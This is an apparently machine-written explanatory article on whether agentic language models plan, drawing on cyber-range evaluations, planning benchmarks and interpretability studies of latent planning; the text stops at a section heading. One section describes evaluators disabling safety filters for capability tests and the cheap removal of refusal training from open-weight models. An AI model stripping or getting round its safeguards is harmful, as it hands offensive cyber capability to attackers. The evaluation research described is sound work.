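# Reasoning, planning and search in agentic language models, and what cyber tasks show of them

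## What an agentic language model is, and what a cyber task asks of it

An agentic language model, or agent for short, is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a computer program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next action. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and deal with customers. Security researchers also direct them to break into computers, mostly inside closed test networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports that an agent completed a simulated 32-step attack in 2026. How agents do this is disputed. Some of it may be planning, some may be recall of methods described in the training text, and some may be persistence made possible by computing power.

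### Tokens, training and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common method for building the vocabulary of tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until it reaches a set size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a token is roughly four characters long.

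For any run of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single predictions:

$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid c_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $t_i$ is the token in position $i$, $c_i$ is everything before it, and the bar means "given". To produce text, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

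*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that, because of the random draw, the same input can lead to different outputs, so testers run an agent on the same task several times, often five or ten. It also points out that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change during use, so the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless something outside it stores the text and feeds it back in.

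Training has two main stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes how it uses that knowledge, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs earn rewards or penalties and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, as with chatbots that people find pleasant to talk to, or from a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Van Duijn and colleagues remark that judging an output is typically easier than creating a good one. This is much of the method's appeal, since nobody has to write example solutions.

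Training on checkable answers produced reasoning models, which AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, dates to late 2024. OpenAI's o1 was an early one. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a fairly full public account of how to make such a model. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) explains that the reward had only two parts: accuracy, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code, and format, which required the model to put its reasoning between set markers. The reward did not grade the reasoning itself, yet the model began to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps. DeepSeek's researchers describe this behaviour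 as seeming to emerge on its own.

The researchers also reported that DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and that it did not improve much on its predecessor at software engineering. So at the start of 2025, a model could reason well step by step without being able to act competently through tools.

A reasoning model writes text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube and gives a strained justification for each line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, notices that height matters little to the first two, and settles on the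 coffee bean. The extra text takes computing time, and users can often set how much of it they want. Reasoning systems also sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains, according to the same report.

A chain of thought is text that the model has written, and later tokens depend on it as they depend on all earlier text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it more strongly, as a record of the model's internal reasoning, but whether it faithfully records the computation inside the network is an empirical question.

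### Once round the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold (called a "harness" in many sources), a program that supplies tools, instructions and a store for past results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness.

Suppose a company's website has stopped responding and someone asks an agent to find out why. The scaffold assembles a text containing the request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model reads this and writes a few lines of reasoning: the machine may be off, the network may be at fault, or the web server program may have stopped, and the first is the quickest to check. It then writes a tool call, which is a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to apply it to. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the tool and appends the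 output, which shows that the machine is up.

The scaffold then sends the whole text, now slightly longer, back to the model. The model calls a tool that lists running programs, and the web server is not among them. Next it requests the server's log. The last entry records a failed attempt to write to the disk, so the model checks the disk and finds it full of old backups. It then writes an explanation for the user. Because this output contains no tool call, the scaffold stops.

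*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, sets out the same cycle in a few lines of code and notes that coding agents also run on it. Its robots make exactly one tool call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict. A sensible scaffold also limits the number of turns or the amount of text. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) documents that an agent without such a limit can loop indefinitely.

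The model in this example only wrote text, and another program used that text to act on the server. This loop doesn't require a plan. The model could have chosen each check purely from the output of the last one, or followed a troubleshooting list like those in many manuals, and the transcript would look much the same.

### How much an agent can read, and how much it may spend

At each step, the model works only from its context, the text that the scaffold has just given it. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Windows of recent leading models run from 128,000 tokens to over a million, according to *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that design and manufacture rockets. An agent that works for hours can fill even a large window with tool output. The scaffold then has to drop, summarise or separately store some of the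 text, and the model can no longer use any detail lost in the process. The model can also miss details that are still in the window. *RocketSmith* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which accuracy fell when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long text.

A token budget limits the total number of tokens an agent may process over one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. The model rereads its context at every turn, so input tokens soon make up most of the total. An agent that takes 200 turns with an average context of 50,000 tokens uses ten million tokens, even if it wrote only a small fraction of them.

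Token budgets have grown a great deal. AISI gave earlier models 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short security exercise and has since allowed up to 50 million on the harder ones. Its limit for simulated networks is 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues argue that a low score on a tight budget may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

### The kinds of cyber task

Security work suits the loop well because analysts rarely settle anything with a single answer. They look at evidence, form a hypothesis, run a tool and revise. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine in its review of 100 papers on security agents.

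The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the solver must retrieve a short string of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately weak system. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. An apprentice task requires one to three years in the profession, and an expert task requires at least ten. Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time and have little of the complexity or defensive monitoring of a real network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI built its own larger environments because of these shortcomings.

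Those environments are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent must link many steps across several machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones", the source of the 32-step attack, imitates a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Attacking a range resembles a penetration test, in which the owner of a system authorises someone to try to break in and report how they did it. The main difference is that a penetration test usually targets a working system rather than one built for the exercise.

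Vulnerability research is the search for unknown flaws in software. It may involve no network, only long reading of a program and experiments on it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular's paper on OpenAI's September 2026 model, describes several test suites, one of which includes tasks close to this. That suite uses current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw or prepared route, and gives the agent an objective whose achievement testers can verify.

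Attacks on networks tend to go through the same phases. The attacker first finds out which machines, programs and people are there, then gets in, often through a flaw or a stolen login. This first access usually comes with few permissions, so the attacker tries to gain more rights on the same machine and then move to machines that could not be reached from outside. In the last phase, the attacker pursues the goal itself, such as obtaining a particular file or controlling the whole network. Authors divide this sequence differently; *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) has seven steps, beginning with reconnaissance. The phases also repeat, because the attacker has to explore each newly reached machine.

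This structure makes the tasks informative about planning. An agent may find a login on the first machine that it needs only on the sixth, many hours later. If it handles each output and moves on, it will miss the login's use unless it happens to find it again. An agent may also have to do things that bring no visible progress at the time, such as mapping part of a network, because a later step will depend on them.

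A cyber task also gives the model objective feedback. If the model wrongly assumes that a login works, the machine rejects it, regardless of what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Testers can check success mechanically, by looking for the flag or counting the milestones the agent has passed. Many other benchmarks can't be graded this way. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, for example, a second language model had to grade the answers to the medical and general expert questions.

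A captured flag proves only that the agent got the result. Nie and colleagues point out that final success does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permitted scope. It also does not show whether the agent planned, because an agent that reaches the flag by foresight gets the same score as one that tries a well-known method on every machine in turn.

### Tests with the safeguards off

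Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and often run separate monitors that detect and block harmful exchanges. For capability tests, testers and developers usually switch off some or all of the safeguards against cyber misuse, because a refusal gives no evidence of what the model can do. In its 2026 *Incident Report*, AISI describes its testing conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. AISI also sometimes receives models before release, or versions with different safeguards from the public ones.

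The results therefore do not describe what a customer gets. OpenAI's own testing gives some idea of the gap. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for its predecessor. The gap is much narrower for models whose parameters anyone can download because, as AISI notes, users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and leave the monitors off.

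A model could do more than AISI's results show. AISI often cannot train a model further for its tests, and it does not always build a scaffold for the task or use as much computing power as it might. An attacker with money and patience could do all of these things. On the other hand, AISI's ranges had no active defenders when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

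## What counts as planning, and how to tell it from recall and from trial and error

Automated planning, a field of computer science much older than language models, has an exact definition of planning. Most of the direct evidence on whether language models can plan comes from that field's test problems.

### States, actions and predicted effects

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses the standard definition of planning. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a common toy problem in which a hand stacks blocks on a table, the hand must be holding a block to put it down. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand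 is empty. A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal holds.

In symbols, let $s_{i-1}$ be the set of true facts before the $i$-th action $a_i$. The action is possible if all its preconditions are in $s_{i-1}$, and the next state is then

$$s_i=(s_{i-1}\setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i))\cup \mathrm{add}(a_i)$$

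where $\mathrm{del}(a_i)$ holds the facts that the action makes false and $\mathrm{add}(a_i)$ those it makes true. A sequence of $n$ actions is a valid plan if each action is possible when its turn comes and $s_n$ contains every goal fact. A program can check this by stepping through the sequence, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible. The definition assumes a complete description and actions that always have their listed effects. Neither assumption holds on a real network, where an agent has to discover most of the facts as it goes.

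This defines a plan but not how the agent arrived at it, and a valid plan can be copied from a manual. An agent is planning when it chooses an action because it predicts the action will bring about something that the goal or a later action requires. If it had predicted a different result, it would have chosen differently. Experimenters can test this last condition by changing what the actions lead to and checking whether the agent's choices change to match. The prediction may happen in the chain of thought, or it may happen in the model's internal activations before the model writes anything, which is called latent planning.

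Planning can also draw on memory. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowing what each action does from ordering actions so that they don't undo one another. They grant that language models have broad knowledge of actions, but argue that many supposed demonstrations of planning, such as wedding plans and recipes, hardly test the ordering. Similarly, in a network attack, an agent may know from its training text what a stolen login can be used for without having read anything about the route through that particular network.

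### Reacting, replaying and guessing

A reactive agent chooses each action based only on the latest output, as the agent that found the full disk on the web server may have done. This approach fails when an action's benefit comes only much later.

Replaying means running through a familiar routine whether or not it fits. For example, in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) trained a language model to write plans, then gave it Blocksworld problems with unfamiliar names, in which "pick up" had become "attack" and "stack" had become "overcome". The model tended to ignore the new description and produce the original Blocksworld actions. One of these was to put down "object 1", an object that existed in neither version of the problem.

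Guessing is trying things until one works, and the number of tries it takes depends heavily on feedback. Suppose four actions are possible at each step and only one ten-step sequence reaches the goal. A random sequence then succeeds about once in a million attempts, since $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$. But if the agent learns after every step whether it chose correctly, and a wrong choice does no harm, it needs at most four tries per step, or 40 in all. Cyber tasks often provide such feedback, so a long successful attack is weaker evidence of planning than its length suggests.

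### Telling them apart by behaviour

Three changes to a task help to distinguish planning from recall and from trial and error. The first is to rename all the objects and actions but keep the rules the same. This should change only the wording of a plan, but a routine tied to the old words will fail. The second is to break a step by making one of its preconditions false after the agent has started. The third is to add a shortcut. An agent that compares predicted effects should take it, while one replaying a routine will take the longer route.

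The broken step is the most relevant to agents. Suppose, for example, that a company has authorised a test of its network. The agent controls an office computer, has found a staff login there, and must retrieve a marked file from the archive server.

| Step | What must hold first | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the network | The agent controls the office computer | The agent knows the archive server's address |
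| 2. Sign in to the archive server | The agent knows the address and has a working login | The agent has access to the server |
| 3. Retrieve the file | The agent has access to the server | The agent has the file |

If the company changes the password after step 1, only step 2 has to change. The address is still correct, and step 3 works with any form of access to the server. An agent that plans therefore keeps the map, finds another login or another way in, and retrieves the file as before. An agent replaying a routine goes on to step 3 and fails, or starts over and maps the network again. An agent that guesses may try the old login on every other machine.

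A reacting agent is harder to tell from a planner, because it too may respond to the rejected login by looking for another. The timing of their actions can distinguish them. Suppose that, while mapping the network, the agent finds a notice that all staff passwords will change at noon. A planner would sign in before noon or look for a replacement early. An agent that responds only to the latest output has no reason to act until the login fails. Even then, one success proves little, because any troubleshooting guide might contain the rule "if a login fails, look for another". Testers would have to break different steps at different points, so that no short list of rules covered them all.

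*PlanBench* includes a version of the broken-step test. In Blocksworld, the test program carries out part of a correct plan, stops when the hand is holding a block, and reports that the block is now on another block and the hand is empty. The model must plan again from there. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, succeeded on 289 of 600 problems, compared with 206 when it planned from the beginning. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at replanning, since some of the work may already have been done. The program also accepted any valid new plan, so the score doesn't show whether the model repaired the affected steps or started over.

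None of the benchmark's tests opens a shortcut midway. The closest is a test in which only an optimal plan counts, where GPT-4 scored 198 of 600. A plan's validity is little evidence of whether a model would notice a shortcut, as one of GPT-4's answers on the ordinary test shows. The goal was to put an orange block on a red one that already had nothing on top of it. GPT-4 moved the red block to the table first and took six steps where four would have done, but this counted as a success because the plan was valid.

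### The argument from renaming

Of these tests, researchers have used renaming by far the most, and the best-known sceptical argument about language models rests on it:

1. Planning depends on the rules of a problem and not on its names, so it should survive renaming.
2. The scores of language models collapse when the names of objects and actions change.
3. So the models retrieve familiar patterns and do not plan.

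The idea behind premise 1 predates language models. In 1998 Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs, known as classical planners, did not depend on a particular subject. Classical planners search through possible states by applying the rules, and the names make no difference to them. Valmeekam and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, writing that reasoning "should be robust to name change".

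People also do worse after renaming, which is a problem for this premise. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists gave people versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that kept the structure of the rules but told a story about monsters and globes. The hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the original, although a later experiment, in which people worked on a computer screen, found much smaller differences. Nobody would conclude that these people couldn't plan. They had to understand an unfamiliar description before they could plan with it, which a classical planner never has to do. Premise 1 is more plausible if it allows a system that can plan to take longer and make more errors after renaming. We don't know how much worse it could reasonably do on Blocksworld, because the human comparison is missing. Valmeekam and colleagues found that 39 of 50 people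 could solve a Blocksworld problem, but tested them only with the ordinary names.

Premise 2 was true of GPT-4, and the drop was too large to be explained by slight confusion. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. With misleading names it solved one, and with random strings it solved none. A prompt that made it track the state and justify every action raised the score on misleading names to 54, or 9%. When a checking program pointed out its errors for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 corrected 41 of 50 failed ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 with misleading names. The conclusion that it relied mostly on familiar patterns seems right for this model.

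Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful for supplying rough knowledge and candidate plans, which a separate program with guaranteed correctness then checks. They called this arrangement LLM-Modulo.

Later models have since undermined premise 2 as a general claim. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports tests in which OpenAI's o1 models solved 247 of 600 problems with misleading names, after one worked example, and 224 of 600 with random names and no example. Familiar names can't explain success on over a third of the problems with random names. The models still did much worse than the classical planner Fast Downward, which solved all 600 in each set and took about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took more than a minute.

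Whether a lower score supports the conclusion depends on what goes wrong when the names change. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems, keeping the rules and the length of the shortest plan the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older openly available model, solved 27 problems with the ordinary names, 19 with half of them replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures came from actions that were badly written or whose preconditions did not hold. The sample is small, and the uncertainty ranges for the ordinary and fully renamed problems overlap slightly. Still, a gradual decline is what one would expect if each strange name made mistakes more likely, and it fits poorly with a model that either has the routine or doesn't. Other set-ups still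 fail completely. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reports 0% for direct planning by a language model on both the misleading and the random versions of Blocksworld.

To find the most harmful names they could, Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to invent new vocabularies, rewarding it whenever a reasoning model's plan failed. When the task was to fetch a key and open a locked door on a grid, DeepSeek-R1 planned correctly 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the small model's invented names. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93%, 57% and 16%. In Blocksworld, however, random words harmed o4-mini almost as much as the invented names did, lowering its score from 92% to 44%, compared with 40% for the invented names.

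They then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names meant, using a simpler grid task. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once the task was rewritten with its translations. So the model had what it needed to understand the problem, but it often failed to combine translating and planning unprompted. A fair objection is that translation only turned an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, which the model could solve from memory. Answering this objection requires problems that a model solves without recognising them.

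### Larger puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another sceptical argument relies on changing the size of the problem instead of its names. Someone who knows a method for the Tower of Hanoi can apply it to any number of disks, whereas memorised solutions work only for the sizes memorised. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on several puzzles that they enlarged step by step by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people to ferry across a river. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. As the puzzles grew further, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached somewhat larger sizes first. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that both kinds of model have the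 same fundamental limits.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues on several grounds that a score of zero need not show a failure of reasoning. The models' output length is limited. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, so a model could have the right method and still run out of room to list the moves. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, so a model could only fail. And the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but a simple rule produces each of them.

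The unsolvable puzzles are a fault in the test, and failures on them should not count. The objection about output length applies only where the required answer is long, so it doesn't explain failures on puzzles with short solutions. The exchange does establish that a fall to zero doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a method.

### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a November 2025 paper since revised to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. There were 45 tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, parcel delivery, lift control and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The tasks were also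 much harder than the usual ones. Blocksworld problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while theirs had up to 477 blocks and some plans ran to over a thousand steps.

Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, with two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt, no tools and no feedback, and a program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced all the names. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a section of the 2023 competition, and researchers in this field often use LAMA for comparison.

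| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, leads the best classical planner by too little to mean much, because each model attempted each task only once and the scores vary by a few tasks for no obvious reason. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and only 35 with ordinary ones. Comparing the columns is more informative. Renaming reduced the number of tasks solved by about two fifths for DeepSeek-R1 and about a quarter for GPT-5, but by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote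 far more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. This is consistent with the weaker form of premise 1, in which unfamiliar names make the work slower and a little less reliable.

Random names do not rule out recall completely, because a model may recognise a problem by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, parcel delivery and a floor-painting problem, but never the other four. If its success depended on recognition, renaming should have lowered its score most on those other four. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the four problems it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it did not. These numbers are small, and a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it in its written reasoning.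 Still, the result is close to the evidence the sceptic asked for, and it favours planning.

The set-up also excludes trial and error with feedback on each step, because the model had to write down the whole plan before anything checked it. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's, for a lift-control task, had 1,729. The model could still try out moves in its chain of thought, but it had to predict their effects itself, which is part of planning as defined here. An agent on a network, by contrast, can find out what an action does by taking it.

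The models did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions recurs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, against 31 for the best classical planner, and all 45 about collecting spanners and tightening nuts. On tasks that involve coordinating several planetary rovers, it solved 16 where LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld it often took every block down to the table and rebuilt the stacks from there, a well-known strategy that always works. This is a kind of routine, but a flexible one, because the model still has to keep track of hundreds of blocks and work out which one it can move next. Much of what looks like planning in these models may be applying a general routine to a new case.

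Such a recipe can also produce plans that are longer than necessary, and the main test did not penalise this, because it counted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. These planners also typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run.

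## Planning inside the network before anything is written

In latent planning, a model's internal activations hold information about later output, and that information shapes what the model writes now. Unlike a plan in the chain of thought, it leaves no text to read. In a simple case, a model writes "an" rather than "a" because the noun to come is "accountant".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning internally only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce that word or idea. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word or idea. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation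 may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway. Requiring both fits the general definition of planning, since the model must choose its earlier words for the sake of the later one.

### Reading the activations and altering them

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every token's position. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record or overwrite the activation at any layer and position.

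Probing only records them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied it to rhyming couplets, in which the last word has to fit a word from many tokens earlier. They gave a model the first lines of 1,000 couplets, let it write the second lines, and stored the activations. They then trained a simple separate program, the probe, to predict the rhyming word from the activation at one layer and position:

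$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers set by training the probe, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The test used 200 further couplets. If a probe at the end of the first line predicts the rhyme well, the activation already contains information about the rhyme before the model starts the second line. For comparison, probes for the token eight places ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

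A probe that predicts a model's later output from its activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far in advance, although the task requires no planning. An attention head may also have copied information to a position where no later computation uses it.

Activation patching tests whether the information has an effect:

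1. The experimenter runs the model on a line that ends in "fear" and stores the activation at a chosen layer and position.
2. The experimenter runs it again on the same line with "fright" in place of "fear", and overwrites the activation at that layer and position with the stored one.
3. The model writes the second line, and the experimenter checks which of the two words it rhymes with.

In one of Ma and Rui's patched runs, the model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The runs differed only in that activation, so it must have caused the change in rhyme. Replacing the activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced a "fear" rhyme, so not just any disturbance would have had the same effect.

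A related method, steering, adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation. The vector is often the average difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as lines ending in "-ing" words and lines ending in "-ight" words.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end. The researchers expected this, and they had set out to show that the model did not plan, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the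 thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

To see what the model was doing, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, in which 30 million units called features replaced the original neurons. Features are easier to interpret than neurons because each tends to be active for one recognisable idea. At the line break after "grab it", before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

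Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, and it ended its line with "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) quote the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit" in *What's the plan?*. When Lindsey and colleagues instead added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The intervention worked at the line break but at no other token they tried.

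The middle of the line also changed, which is the evidence for backward planning. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, and these made the word "like" more probable. With "rabbit" suppressed, the comparison disappeared. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote a different line that led to that word, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

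This is strong evidence that the model planned in these poems, because the researchers altered the model itself and the earlier words changed along with the ending, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

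### Smaller models and the same couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. It continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well. They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a particular later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and made the later word disappear. No feature met these conditions at any point in the line. The features for "habit" began to affect the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Gemma-2-2B had improvised the rhyme, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

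The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When it was about to write a comma, a feature for the digit "1" was already active, eight tokens before the model needed that digit to refer to the second item. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next.

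Maar and colleagues conclude more broadly that latent planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They steered 23 open models toward a different rhyme at the last word of a couplet's first line. In all but the models worst at rhyming, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Gemma 2 9B, for example, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the rest of the second line prepared for its ending, they removed the first line and the final word and had each model supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

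The two groups disagree partly because Nainani and colleagues required a plan for a specific word, while Maar and colleagues accepted one for a rhyme sound. Steering at the last word of the first line may mainly change the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with, much as editing the prompt would. In that case, even an improvising model would change its rhyme. The gap-filling test is better evidence, but a model could pass it by preparing the rhyme only in the last few words. When Maar and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B more closely, the attention heads that carried the rhyme affected its output mostly towards the end of the line. "Universal" therefore seems too strong if planning means settling on an ending before starting the line.

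### Whether it grows with scale

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks where a small word depends on a later one. A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle-sized ones improved with size, and the 14-billion model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Failure to find the answer can't fully explain the smaller models' mistakes, because on a similar task about counting dogs, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

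The researchers found features inside the models for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features' strength by five corrected many of the errors, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and doesn't require planning.

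Couplets gave a less impressive result. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced the new one about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. To test whether the new line led up to the new rhyme, they cut off the last word and had the steered model supply it, once after the new wording and once after the original. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme either way, which suggests the new wording had not prepared for it. The model seems to start the second line with little preparation and retrieve the rhyme near the end. There were hints that it planned a few words ahead for stock phrases such as "in the night".

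Latent planning increased with size in this model family, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead. The result provides little direct evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training might matter as well as size. In pre-training, the model always sees the correct preceding words, even if it would have written something else, so failing to prepare for a later word is penalized little. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, where bad preparation affects what it writes next, and this may put more pressure on it to plan. Developers train reasoning models this way, so the hypothesis matters for agents, but the study did not test it.

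### Where the plan sits

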